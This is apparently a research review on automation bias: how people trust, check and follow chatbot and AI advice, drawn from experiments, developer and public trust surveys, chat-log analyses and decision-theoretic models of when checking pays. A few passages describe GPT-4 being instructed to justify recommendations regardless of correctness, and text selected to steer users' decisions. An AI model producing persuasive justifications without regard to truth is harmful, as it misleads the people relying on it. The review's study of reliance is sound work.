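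These percentages are less reliable than they look because they are averages of individual rates, each based on only a few cases. The model was wrong on about three of each person's ten cases, and a reversal was possible only where the person had first been right. Averages of this kind can't be combined like simple counts, so people given no explanation switched in 31 percent of all disagreements with the model, which is lower than both of their figures in the table. He and colleagues added the GPT-4 group as a follow-up that was not in their preregistered plan. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, and every group did worse on average than the model alone.

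*From Text to Trust* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found no such effect in an experiment. Participants predicted either whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year or whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. They all received recommendations from a statistical model that was right 76 percent of the time on income and 62 percent on reoffending. Some also saw GPT-4's explanation of how each fact about the person might have led to the recommendation, either all at once or one fact at a time. GPT-4 had no access to the model's actual reasoning, and the researchers instructed it to justify the recommendation whether or not it was right.

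Adding this text did not significantly change accuracy, over-reliance or under-reliance on either task. Each group had between 40 and 61 people, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Participants could only agree or disagree with each point and could not ask questions, so the experiment tested the effect of LLM-written reasons rather than of conversation with an LLM.

Li and colleagues then built an algorithm to choose which of GPT-4's points to show, based on how it predicted each would affect the person's decision. When it estimated that the recommendation was probably wrong, it chose points meant to steer people away from it. This reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy compared with other ways of presenting the text. LLM-written reasons can therefore lower reliance as well as raise it, depending on which ones people read. In Xu's dermatology experiments, such reasons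 made wrong advice more harmful to members of the public.

Industrial users don't say that they would rely more on a chatbot than on a dashboard. In *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), people who used a chatbot for industrial tasks were about as willing to rely on its output alone as people who used a dashboard. Participants in *Comparing LLM-Based Conversational and Graphical Interfaces for Industrial Decision Tasks* (2026) found a chatbot convenient but leaned towards the dashboard as the one they could use with confidence. They said the chatbot's answers were easy to get but hard to inspect. They often used those answers to finish the task despite doubting them, so their caution may not have protected them from errors.

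None of these experiments gave one group a general chatbot's own answer and another group, doing the same task, the same answer from an alarm or a classifier. The experiment by He comes closest, but there GPT-4 only explained another model's prediction.

Conversation may add little to reliance. In He's experiment, the reversal rate was 77 percent with the scripted chat and 71 percent with the dashboard, a difference that could be chance. The higher rate with GPT-4 could come from the freedom to ask anything, the fluency of its replies or the extra time people spent with it. Spatharioti's tool could not converse, yet everyone who received a wrong answer from it on the 4Runner acted on it, so a direct answer seems to be enough for people to rely on it. Conversation could make it easier to question an answer, but people with Spatharioti's tool could already send another query and rarely did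 so without a warning.

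## Does the trust people report in chatbots predict whether they check the answers?

People often use chatbot answers that they say they doubt, as the industrial users described above did. But when people rate a particular assistant just before it advises them, their ratings closely track how often they take its advice. Their opinion of AI in general predicts this less reliably. Few researchers have measured whether people check the answers at all.

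### What the surveys ask

Survey questions about trust cover at least four things: trust in AI generally, trust in the accuracy of its output, willingness to rely on it, and the habit of checking it. Someone might object to AI companies holding their data but think a chatbot is usually right about cooking, and follow its recipes every night without comparing them with others. This person would report low trust in AI, high trust in its accuracy and a strong willingness to rely on it, but those answers wouldn't show that they don't check.

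Small differences in wording also affect how much trust people report. The Letter Two's *Developer Confidence in AI Is Dropping, Even as Use Rises* (2025) reports that 46 percent of developers distrusted the accuracy of AI output in the 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. *Results from the 2026 State of Code Developer Survey are here!* (2026) describes a survey of more than 1,100 developers in October 2025 by Sonar, a company that sells software for checking code. In that survey, 96 percent did not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, according to the Japanese news report *AIコーディングが日常化、だが「コードを信頼できない」「検証もやり切れない」* (@IT, 2026). The wording probably explains much of the gap, because a person who expects the code to be right nine times in ten does not fully trust it but may not say they distrust it.

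*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2025 edition of an international survey by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, which questioned more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. The fieldwork ran from November 2024 to January 2025, according to Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025). Gillespie and colleagues define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to an AI system, and measured it by how willing people were to rely on a system's output and share information with it. They asked separately whether people considered AI systems trustworthy, meaning technically able, safe and ethical.

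In the survey, 46 percent of people were willing to trust AI systems, but 58 percent considered them trustworthy, 66 percent used AI regularly, and 72 percent accepted its use at least moderately. A journalist could therefore cite the survey as evidence that most people trust AI or that most don't. People also had more faith in AI's ability to give accurate and helpful output (65 percent) than in its safety and ethics (52 percent). A low overall score may therefore reflect worries about privacy or fairness, which don't give people a reason to check a chatbot's factual answers, such as the date of a battle.

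### Trust has fallen as use has risen

Gillespie and colleagues compared answers from 17 countries in 2022 and 2024. The share of people willing to rely on AI systems fell from 52 to 43 percent overall and declined in 12 of the countries. The largest drop was in Japan, from 43 to 21 percent. The share who considered AI trustworthy also fell, while the share worried about it rose from 49 to 62 percent. Over the same period, more employees began using AI at work.

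The percentages make the change look larger than it was for a typical person. Average willingness to rely fell from 4.3 to 4.0 on the seven-point scale. Anyone who moved one step, from "somewhat willing" to "neither willing nor unwilling", dropped out of the 52 percent. ChatGPT also came out in late 2022, so people probably had different products in mind when they answered the same question two years later.

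Stack Overflow's surveys show a similar decline among developers. The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping* (2025) reports that the share who trusted the accuracy of AI output fell from 43 percent in 2024 to 33 percent in 2025. Distrust rose from 31 to 46 percent, so some developers who had been neutral must have come to distrust the tools too. Yet Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that the share using AI tools rose from 44 percent in 2023 to 62 percent in 2024 and 79 percent in 2025.

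| Survey | What people reported | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gillespie and colleagues, 17 countries | Willing to rely on AI systems | 52% (2022) | 43% (2024) |
| Gillespie and colleagues, 17 countries | Consider AI systems trustworthy | 63% (2022) | 56% (2024) |
| Stack Overflow, developers | Trust the accuracy of AI output | 43% (2024) | 33% (2025) |
| Stack Overflow, developers | Use AI tools | 62% (2024) | 79% (2025) |

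Part of the last increase may come from a change in the survey question. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) explains that Stack Overflow asked developers through 2024 whether they currently used AI tools, then in 2025 asked how often they used them. A developer who opens a chatbot once a month might answer "no" to the old question and "monthly or infrequently" to the new one, which counts as use. The share who either used AI tools or planned to use them rose by only 8 points that year, from 76 to 84 percent. The new wording does not affect the 18-point rise in use from 2023 to 2024.

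A more serious weakness is that Stack Overflow surveys volunteers and recruits them partly through its own site. If the developers who like chatbots most have stopped visiting a site where people answer programming questions, respondents will seem more sceptical each year even if nobody changes their mind. That is a guess, but the number of respondents did fall from over 49,000 in 2025 to 30,903 in 2026.

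Stack Overflow (2026) published its 2026 results on 6 October, but they don't yet show whether trust is still falling. Almost half of the respondents said they trusted AI when they could easily verify its work, and only 6.6 percent were willing to trust it for important decisions, according to Libnanews' *Developers* (2026). Neither figure can be compared directly with the earlier ones, which measured trust in accuracy without these conditions. Use seems to have levelled off, since 17.2 percent reported using no AI tools, according to TechRadar's *New study shows concerning rise in developer burnout*.

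The Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked Americans a different question, whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. Half were more concerned in 2025, up from 37 percent in 2021. By 2025, about a third of American adults had used ChatGPT, roughly twice the share of two years earlier. But the question measures mood more than trust, since believing that AI works well can make a person worry that it will destroy jobs.

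All of these surveys compare different samples over time. Within a single survey, the pattern is the opposite, and people who use AI more also trust it more. Gillespie and colleagues found a correlation of 0.48 between trust and use, so trust accounts for about 23 percent of the variation in use. Some of this may reflect differences between countries, because people in emerging economies both trust AI more (57 percent compared with 39 percent in advanced economies) and use it more (80 percent compared with 58). Among developers in 2025, 49 percent of daily users trusted AI, compared with 30 percent of weekly users, according to Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026).

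The people who trust AI most may use it most in any given year, even while everyone's trust declines. It is therefore a mistake to infer from falling trust that people are using chatbots less, or from rising use that they trust them more.

### What people say about checking

Gillespie and colleagues suggest that people have become more aware of AI's limitations and now rely on it in "a more considered" way. But they measured people's willingness to rely on AI, and respondents' reports of what they actually did are less reassuring. About two in three employees reported relying on AI output at work without evaluating it, and more than half said they had made mistakes because of AI. Only about half of students regularly engaged critically with the tools and their output.

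The two-in-three figure needs some caution because it combines employees who once pasted in an unread summary with those who do so every day. The importance of the work also matters, since people don't need to evaluate every suggestion for something minor, such as the title of an office party.

Sonar's survey comes closer to comparing trust with checking. In it, 96 percent of developers did not fully trust AI-generated code, but only 48 percent always checked it before committing it (adding it to a project's recorded history). Even if the 4 percent who fully trusted the code were all among the 52 percent who did not always check it, at least 48 percent of developers had some doubt about the code and still did not always check it.

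This is good evidence that doubting the code does not guarantee checking it, but the doubters may still have checked more often than the others. So few developers trusted the code completely that comparing the two groups would not reveal much. Some unchecked code may also have been unimportant, since 88 percent of the developers used AI for prototypes. Sonar also has a commercial interest in the finding because it sells a way to check code.

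All of these figures depend on what people remember and are willing to admit. Someone who thinks they ought to check may exaggerate how often they do. People may also differ on whether glancing at an answer and finding it plausible counts as a check. Researchers can study checking more directly by looking at what people do in their conversations with chatbots.

### What conversation logs can show

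In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues used an automated, privacy-preserving method to analyse about 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. They looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation might distort users' view of reality, lead them to value judgements that were not really their own, or lead them to act against their values. This potential was severe in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, though more common when people discussed relationships and other personal matters. In some cases Claude wrote entire personal messages that users apparently sent word for word.

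The low rate is not an estimate of automation bias, because disempowerment and automation bias can occur separately. A user who accepts a wrong answer about a tax deadline that they could easily have looked up has made an ordinary commission error, but the conversation need not show any sign of disempowerment. A user can also let a chatbot decide what they should value without accepting a false statement. Users in the study gave higher approval ratings to conversations with more disempowerment potential, so their approval was a poor sign that they were keeping their own judgement.

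Another Anthropic study, the *AI Fluency Index* (2026), comes closer to measuring how often people check. It looked for 11 behaviours in 9,830 conversations from January 2026. When Claude produced something finished, such as a document or an app, users were about 4 percentage points less likely to check facts and 3 points less likely to question its reasoning. They also gave more detailed instructions, so they weren't simply less engaged. They may have thought a polished product needed no checking, or they may have tested it after the conversation, for example by running the app.

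Researchers can't tell these explanations apart from chat logs alone. Suppose two people ask a chatbot for the maximum dose of a painkiller and both reply "thanks". If one then reads the leaflet in the packet and the other just takes the tablets, their logs look the same. Logs also don't record a search in another browser tab, a call to a colleague or a decision to ignore the answer. They don't record what the user believed beforehand either, so an accepted answer may have confirmed something the user already knew.

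Researchers who rely on chat logs can also mistake a poor check for a good one. One of the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* questioned ChatGPT about a case it had invented, and a researcher counting such questions would have recorded this as verification. To measure checking properly, researchers would need to record what people do outside the chat and know which answers were wrong. They would also need to test what people took in, as in Manzey's second experiment.

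A log of someone's interactions with an assistant is also a weak guide to how much they trust it. In *Adjust for Trust* (2026), Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate people's trust in an AI assistant from their past interactions with it, including how often it had been right. On sessions not used to build the estimates, the best method's estimates had a correlation of only 0.51 with people's own ratings of their trust.

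### Trust and reliance in the same people

Srinivasan and Thomason mainly tested whether an AI assistant can reduce people's errors by adapting its behaviour to how much they trust it. They first ran a preliminary study to measure how trust relates to reliance. Each participant worked through 30 problems in a two-stage design, and the AI stated its confidence with each answer. Participants then learned the correct answer and rated from 0 to 10 how much they trusted the AI to help with the task. Sixty members of the public answered school science questions with two options, and twenty doctors diagnosed fictional patients from lists of symptoms, choosing among four options.

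The AI was simulated. It was right 71 percent of the time overall in two versions of the experiment, and 64 percent of the time in the third, which used science questions and an overconfident AI. Srinivasan and Thomason looked only at problems where a person's first answer differed from the AI's, and compared the person's latest trust rating with what they did next. People gave that rating before seeing the new advice, so they could not have used it to justify following the advice afterward, as they could have with the trust scores in Shaw and Nave's experiments.

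Across the three versions, the correlation between trust and switching to the AI's answer ranged from 0.80 to 0.95. Trust's correlation with over-reliance, the share of the AI's wrong answers that people switched to, ranged from 0.50 to 0.78, and its correlation with under-reliance ranged from −0.90 to −0.74. Doctors accepted 26 percent of wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8 percent when it was lower. But when their trust was low, they rejected 68 percent of correct diagnoses, compared with 40 percent otherwise.

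These correlations are much higher than psychologists usually find between an attitude and a single act because of how Srinivasan and Thomason calculated them. They grouped responses by reported trust level, calculated one rate for each level, and correlated those rates with the levels. Averaging removes most of the differences between individual decisions. Suppose people switched 40 percent of the time at a trust rating of 0 and 60 percent at a rating of 10, with the rate rising steadily in between. The correlation between the levels and the rates would be a perfect 1. If every rating were equally common, the correlation between trust and individual decisions would be only about 0.13, so knowing someone's rating would hardly help to predict their next decision.

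The differences among doctors in this study were larger than in that example, at least at the extremes. Even so, doctors with high trust rejected about three-quarters of the wrong diagnoses that conflicted with their own.

It is also unclear how much of the pattern is due to trust itself. A person who knows little science may see the AI outperform them, come to trust it, and be unable to spot its next mistake. Weak knowledge would then explain both the trust and the error. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving people of similar ability the same questions and varying only how accurate the AI had been earlier.

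The researchers also ran an experiment on the science questions with Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta. When the 30 people in the comparison group had trust ratings above 8, they switched to 56 percent of the model's wrong answers that conflicted with their own. Each question had only two options, so anyone who disagreed with a wrong answer had been right at first, and 56 percent is also the reversal rate. When their trust was below 5, they rejected 65 percent of the right answers that conflicted with their own. Both high and low trust therefore led to many errors.

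General attitudes predict behaviour less consistently. Srinivasan and Thomason cite earlier studies in which people's general tendency to trust did not predict their reliance on AI, but in Beck's experiment, favourable attitudes to AI did predict how many wrong suggestions people accepted a week later. Psychologists have long known that attitudes predict behaviour better when both concern the same thing. A rating of how well this assistant helps with these questions should therefore predict behaviour better than an opinion of "AI systems", which also include recruitment software and hospital scanners.

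These experiments measured whose answer people chose, not whether they checked it. Manzey's second experiment recorded both trust and checking. Students who had seen the aid fail kept checking it even as their trust in it recovered. The same might not hold for a chatbot, but this result is a reason not to assume that checking declines as trust rises.

### Why people rely on answers they say they doubt

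Some people lack a good alternative to using a chatbot. More than three-quarters of the students in the Melbourne survey had felt unable to complete their work without AI, and half of the employees feared being left behind if they didn't use it. People in this position may keep using a chatbot even as their opinion of it gets worse. They may also have no better answer of their own to replace the one it gives them.

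Another reason is that people want to save effort. Checking means doing part of the work the chatbot was supposed to remove, so a person who doubts the answer may still put off checking until something looks wrong. One of Srinivasan and Thomason's experiments supports this idea, though only with the simulated AI and the science questions. When people had reported high trust, the researchers made them wait ten seconds after seeing the advice before they could answer. The pause reduced over-reliance even though it gave them no new information, so some of their earlier errors must have come from answering too quickly rather than from a settled belief that the AI knew better. Skitka's students, who underrated their aid and followed it anyway, may have been saving effort in the same way.

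People can also distrust AI in general while trusting a particular answer. They presumably ask more often about subjects where the chatbot has served them well, and the answer may come with reassuring details such as citations. Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, watched 20 students use Microsoft's Copilot, a chatbot built into the Edge browser, to research a cooking ingredient and plan a day out. Citations made the answers seem more trustworthy, but the students didn't feel a need to open them. When Copilot failed to give them what they wanted, they frequently blamed their own phrasing, which gave them little reason to be more suspicious of the next answer.

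The sample was small, and the researchers asked the students to begin with Copilot, so the study can't show how often people check answers in everyday life. It does show how a check can miss an error. Students who checked a fact often went to the same sources Copilot had used, which could reveal that Copilot had misread a page but not that the page itself was wrong.

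## When is following a wrong answer a bias, and when is it a reasonable bet?

Someone who accepts a chatbot's answer without checking it may be making a reasonable choice. Suppose an encyclopedia has one error in every thousand entries. A reader who never consults a second source will believe every error they come across, so they follow wrong advice 100 percent of the time they receive it. That reader isn't obviously biased, because checking a thousand entries to catch one mistake would usually take more time than the mistake is worth.

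Researchers who study chatbots accept this point. Shaw and Nave wrote that "cognitive surrender is not inherently irrational", according to the news report *research finds ai users scarily willing to surrender their cognition to llms* (2026), and Marcoccia and colleagues concede that following AI advice is usually rational. But according to *A Survey of AI Reliance* (Eckhardt, Kühl and colleagues, 2024), researchers commonly infer over-reliance whenever a person follows incorrect advice, regardless of what that person could have known at the time.

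People can follow wrong advice less often and still make worse decisions. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that is right on seven of ten yes-or-no decisions. A person who always follows it gets seven right. Someone who tries to be careful, but can't tell which three recommendations are wrong, might reject three at random. On average, they would follow only 70 percent of the wrong advice but get just 5.8 decisions right.

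### When a check is worth its cost

Let q be the chance that an answer is wrong, d the chance that a check finds the error, L the loss from acting on the error, and c the resources a check uses, in the same units as L. A check prevents an average loss of q × d × L, so it is worthwhile when q × d × L is greater than c.

Suppose a check finds 90 percent of errors (d = 0.9), acting on an error loses 100 units, and each check uses 3. If 6 percent of answers are wrong, a check saves 0.06 × 0.9 × 100 = 5.4 units on average, so checking is worthwhile. At a 2 percent error rate it saves only 1.8, which is less than it uses. Over a thousand answers at that rate, a person who checks nothing loses 2,000 units to errors, while one who checks everything uses 3,000 on checking and still loses 200 to missed errors. The best policy at the 2 percent rate is therefore to check nothing, even though that means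 following every wrong answer.

The conclusion changes with the stakes. If the loss from acting on an error is 1,000 instead of 100, a check is worth 18 even when only 2 percent of answers are wrong. A person can therefore reasonably accept everything a chatbot says about films but not everything it says about drug doses, even if it is equally accurate on both.

The value of q should also reflect anything the person can notice without checking. Suppose again that 2 percent of answers are wrong, and that half of the wrong answers and 5 percent of the right ones look odd. About 17 percent of the odd-looking answers are then wrong, so checking one is worth about 15. Only about 1 percent of the others are wrong, so checking one is worth less than 1. A person who checks only the odd-looking answers is doing the best they can, and will still follow 55 percent of the wrong ones.

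Some people say they check in roughly this way. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38 percent of participants said they always verified language model output, and 51 percent said they did so selectively. One said they were more likely to check when a mistake would matter more, when the answer seemed illogical, and when they knew too little to judge it themselves. Others checked only when an answer seemed wrong or strange, which works poorly if a chatbot's wrong answers read as smoothly as its right ones.

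People may also have to choose between accepting an answer and working it out alone. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, show that a rational person should accept the AI's answer when

P(AI) ≥ P(human) − λ / (γ + β),

where P(AI) and P(human) are the chances that the AI and the unaided person are right, λ is the cost of the effort, γ is the reward for a right answer and β is the penalty for a wrong one. If the reward and the penalty are both 50 and the effort costs 3, someone who would be right 90 percent of the time alone should accept advice that is right 87 percent of the time. They will make slightly more errors, but the effort of avoiding them would cost more.

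A choice that is reasonable for the person making it can still be bad for someone else. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who decides whether to delegate a task to an AI and how carefully to verify the result. The worker's benefit from verifying has the same form as the rule above, except that the loss is reduced by the effort of redoing the task and by the chance of getting it wrong again. In the paper's illustrative numbers, the difference between success and failure is worth 14 to the worker and 26 to the institution. The worker may therefore skip checks that the institution would want, even without any bias or mistaken belief about the AI. Similarly, a doctor who saves ten minutes by accepting a diagnosis doesn't suffer most of the harm if it is wrong.

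### Relying too much and relying in the wrong places

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares people with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same case, the person's answer and the AI's, and chooses whichever answer is more likely to be right. The paper defines a person's reliance level as how often they choose the AI's answer when it differs from their own. A person over-relies if that level is higher than the ideal decision-maker's. Because the ideal decision-maker will also sometimes follow wrong advice, a person who does so isn't necessarily over-relying.

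Suppose a person and a chatbot disagree on 200 yes-or-no questions. The person is right on 80 of the 100 questions in their own field, and the chatbot is right on 90 of the other 100. A person who knew this would trust themselves in their own field and the chatbot elsewhere.

| How the person chooses | Chatbot answers chosen | Right answers | Wrong chatbot answers followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideally | 100 | 170 | 10 of 90 |
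| Follows the chatbot outside their field and on 60 questions within it | 160 | 134 | 58 of 90 |
| Follows the chatbot on a random half of each set | 100 | 100 | 45 of 90 |
| Always follows the chatbot | 200 | 110 | 90 of 90 |

The person who follows the chatbot 160 times relies on it too much and loses 36 right answers as a result. Guo and colleagues call this reliance loss. The person who chooses at random follows the chatbot the ideal number of times but on the wrong questions, and loses 70. Guo and colleagues call this discrimination loss, the loss from failing to tell good advice from bad. Always following the chatbot gives 110 right answers and the ideal gives 170, so a person could gain at most 60 by combining the two sets of answers. Dividing both losses by 60 gives a reliance loss of 0.6 and a discrimination loss of about 1.2.

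The two losses need different remedies. A person with a high reliance loss may only need to learn how accurate the chatbot is overall. The random chooser needs help seeing which answers to doubt. A general warning would make them worse off, because the chatbot is right more often than they are across the 200 questions.

Guo and colleagues used this method to reanalyse an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations failed to improve results because they made people over-rely on the AI. People did follow the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this worsened their results only slightly. Following it on the wrong questions worsened them much more.

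In another of the reanalysed experiments, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better than they were that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little by also considering the human answers. Always following the AI, even when it was wrong, would have been close to the best available strategy.

The main calculations probably exaggerate discrimination loss. When every case is different, the data can't show how often the AI would be right on cases just like a given one, so Guo and colleagues assumed the ideal decision-maker knew each outcome. They reached the same conclusions when they grouped similar cases, which avoids that problem. The calculations also assume that thinking takes the ideal decision-maker no effort. A large discrimination loss therefore shows how much better people could have done, but some may have reasonably decided that the extra accuracy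 wasn't worth the effort.

Several experiments suggest that people are poor at telling an LLM's right answers from its wrong ones. In Bo and colleagues' LSAT experiment, participants whose own answer differed from the plain advice switched to it only somewhat more often when it was right than when it was wrong. In He's loan experiment, every group was less accurate than the model alone, so people would have done better on average by following it every time. This was true even of the people who chatted with GPT-4, who showed what looks like extreme over-reliance by giving up most of their right answers when the model disagreed.

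### Do people respond to costs and rewards?

If people are making reasonable bets, they should check the AI's answers more when checking is easier or errors have worse consequences. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested this by asking people which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was wrong about a fifth of the time. Participants first practised with it and learned after each maze whether they had been right, so they had a fair idea of how reliable it was.

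People followed more wrong suggestions on medium mazes than on easy ones. On the hardest mazes, they followed fewer when the AI's route appeared as a highlighted path, which let them check whether it went through a wall. The same route written as "left, up, right" didn't help, presumably because tracing it was about as much work as solving the maze. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it followed a wrong suggestion. People also followed fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent.

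Payment reduced over-reliance in the chatbot experiments too, but didn't remove it. The payments may have been too small to make checking worthwhile, so the over-reliance that remained wasn't necessarily bias. In the maze experiment, even a perfect check was worth only about 10 cents at the higher rate, because the AI was right about four times in five. The researchers usually paid $4 for 20 minutes, so 10 cents was half a minute's pay. Some people may have needed longer than that to solve a maze 50 squares wide.

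The more accurate an aid is, the larger the loss from an error must be to justify checking its answers. In the earlier example, where d is 0.9 and c is 3, that loss must exceed 167 if 2 percent of answers are wrong, and 1,667 if 0.2 percent are. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves a related result for workers whose pay rises in proportion to their accuracy. As the AI's error rate, p, falls, the expected payment needed to keep them making an effort grows at least in proportion to 1/p.

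The remaining errors in Shaw and Nave's experiment are harder to excuse. People who earned money for right answers and got feedback after each puzzle still followed 58 percent of the chatbot's wrong answers. They could solve 64 percent of the puzzles alone, while the chatbot was right only about half the time, so on average they would have done better to ignore it. However, each person had only a few puzzles to discover this from, and those who consulted the chatbot most may have been the worst at solving puzzles.

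Holstein and colleagues paid three groups differently for identifying distorted images. They gave 180 people five minutes to label up to 30 images, and for each one people could accept an AI's label or choose their own. One group earned 6 pence for every correct label. Another earned 3 pence for every correct label, plus 3 pence if they had chosen it themselves. The third group also earned 3 pence for every correct label, plus 6 pence if they had chosen it themselves on an image where the AI had low confidence.

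People without a bonus accepted the AI's label 50.5 percent of the time, compared with 13.0 percent for those who could always earn a bonus and 19.9 percent for those with the targeted one. This suggests that reliance is largely a choice. But accuracy barely changed, at 64.3, 63.2 and 65.3 percent respectively. People also learned to collect the bonus by opting to solve an image and then entering the AI's label anyway. When the bonus was always available, 45 percent of behaviour fitted this pattern, compared with 17 percent without a bonus, though some of these people may have reached the same label independently.

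The targeted bonus raised accuracy from 49.9 to 57.3 percent on images that people usually identified better than the AI. But people were already fairly selective without any bonus, accepting 22 percent of the AI's labels on those images and 73 percent on images where the AI usually did better. They could see both the image and the AI's confidence, so they had more information for judging its answers than most chatbot users have.

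### Errors that people had no reason to expect

In many experiments, the aid is wrong far more often than participants have reason to expect. Shaw and Nave's chatbot was wrong about half the time, and Marcoccia's was nearly always wrong. Lyell and colleagues told medical students that prescribing alerts were occasionally wrong, then gave them faulty alerts for half of the patients who had alerts. A participant whose usual chatbot is wrong 2 percent of the time may sensibly decide not to check the aid's answers, and will then follow every wrong answer the researchers have planted.

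The high error rate makes a policy that works well in everyday life look disastrous in the laboratory, though it doesn't directly inflate the following rate, which counts only wrong answers. A person who never checks will score 100 percent whether 2 or 50 percent of the answers are wrong. A fair test of whether people are unreasonable would let them learn the error rate first, as Vasconcelos and colleagues did. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the AI is usually right.

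A reasonable person should still change their mind quickly after noticing an error. If someone thinks a chatbot has a 99 percent chance of being ordinary, and wrong 2 percent of the time, and a 1 percent chance of being faulty, and wrong half the time, they should expect about 2.5 percent of its answers to be wrong. Using the earlier figures, a check is then worth 2.2, which is too little to justify making it. If they then catch one error, the chance that the chatbot is faulty rises to 20 percent, the chance that its next answer is wrong rises to about 12 percent, and the value of a check rises to 10.5. Manzey's students behaved roughly like this, since few of those who had seen the aid fail followed its later wrong diagnosis.

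People can't learn this way if they never check, which weakens the argument for trusting a reliable source, because that argument assumes they know how reliable the source is. If the person in the example expects to ask a thousand questions, checking the first 20 answers will cost 60. There is a 1 percent chance that the chatbot is faulty. Discovering the fault early would save about 41,000, so the average saving is roughly 410. Occasional checks can therefore be worthwhile even when no single check would be worthwhile on its own. Someone who has never checked a chatbot's answers on a subject that matters to them can't defend this by pointing to its accuracy unless they have other evidence of it.

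Some striking results look more like reasonable bets than bias. The SUV shoppers who accepted a wrong cargo measurement had mostly made correct choices with the same tool on four earlier pairs, and the fifth choice had no real consequences. Many people who copied a chatbot's answers about film details they couldn't remember also seem to have made a reasonable bet.

### Mistakes that a reasonable bet can't explain

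The case for bias is stronger when checking takes almost no effort. Skitka's students followed about two-thirds of the false instructions even though they knew that the gauges on the same screen were accurate. The aid gave about 94 instructions in a little over an hour, so checking every one would have taken a glance every 40 seconds or so. This weakens the possible defense that the students were busy and that the aid raised their overall score. The students also don't seem to have gained much from the effort they saved, since they did no better at tracking the target.

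The stakes in a simulator are also close to zero, which might excuse the students and even the airline pilots who shut down a working engine, but it can't excuse lawyers who file invented cases. If looking up a case costs $50 of a lawyer's time and reliably shows whether the case exists, and filing an invented one brings a $5,000 fine, the lookup is worth the money whenever the chance that the case is invented is above 1 percent. In 2023, a lawyer who had never heard that chatbots invent cases might have put the chance lower, but hundreds of published decisions about such filings have made that excuse much weaker.

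The clearest evidence of bias comes from people who followed wrong advice even after checking it. Some of Manzey's students opened every reading they needed to reject a wrong diagnosis and still followed it, apparently without taking in what the readings showed. There were few such students, but saving effort is a poor explanation for their mistake, because they had already spent the time checking.

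People can also misjudge how likely an answer is to be wrong. In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations made people more confident in a language model's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A person who decides not to check a long answer may sensibly weigh the effort of checking against the harm of a mistake, but underestimate the chance of a mistake because of the answer's length.

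## What does a fair comparison between old aids and chatbots require?

Researchers measure the effect of wrong advice in several ways, and the choice of measure can affect whether people appear more biased with a chatbot or with an older aid. A fair comparison needs the same measure for both, questions of similar difficulty, errors that are about equally easy to spot, and advice delivered in the same way. The best-known experiments on the two kinds of aid differ in almost all of these respects.

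### The measures and what they miss

A Swedish study of ear infections shows how much the choice of measure matters, because readers can calculate several measures from its published counts. Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, asked 259 family doctors, trainees and medical students to diagnose photographs of 21 eardrums as normal, acutely infected, or with fluid behind them but no acute infection. Participants then saw the same photographs in a new order, with probabilities that appeared to come from an AI system but that one of the researchers had made up. These probabilities favoured the right diagnosis for 18 photographs and a wrong one for the other three, which gave 777 judgements with wrong advice.

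| First answer, without advice | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right (322) | 148 | 174 |
| Wrong (455) | 44 | 411 |

The simplest measure is

following rate on wrong advice = final answers that match the wrong advice ÷ cases with wrong advice.

People gave a wrong final answer in 585 of the 777 cases, so the following rate was at most 75 percent. It could be lower because each photograph had two wrong diagnoses, and some people may have chosen the one the AI did not favour. In 411 of the 585 cases, the person had already been wrong without any advice. The following rate does not separate these cases from those in which the advice misled the person.

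Researchers still use agreement more than any other measure. Eckhardt and colleagues found that 29 of 71 articles on reliance counted how often people's answers matched the AI's. In four sets of medical cases, Campagner et al. (2026) found agreement between people and AI as high as 81 percent, but the AI's influence on decision quality varied widely.

The unaided baseline allows a better measure:

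drop from baseline = accuracy alone − accuracy with wrong advice.

In the ear study, accuracy on the three photographs fell from 41.4 to 24.7 percent, a drop of 16.7 points. This is a net figure, since people dropped 174 right answers but found 44 others despite the wrong advice. The drop also can't exceed the accuracy people started with, so it has less room to grow on a hard task. Dividing the drop by people's accuracy without advice gives the share of baseline accuracy lost, which was 40 percent here. That share can mislead when people do very badly without advice. If advice lowers accuracy from 4 to 2 percent, people lose half of their accuracy, but the drop is only 2 points.

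In a two-stage design, researchers can also calculate

reversal rate = right first answers dropped for the aid's wrong one ÷ right first answers that met wrong advice.

This was at most 174 out of 322, or 54 percent. That figure leaves out people who were wrong from the start and might have corrected themselves if the advice had not reassured them. It also includes people who would have changed their minds anyway. According to the study's counts, people dropped 284 of 3,132 right answers, or 9 percent, even when the AI agreed with them. The photographs with wrong advice were harder, so people may have wavered more on those. The 9 percent is only a rough guide, because the same counts imply a final accuracy of 78 percent when the advice was right, while the paper reports 83 percent.

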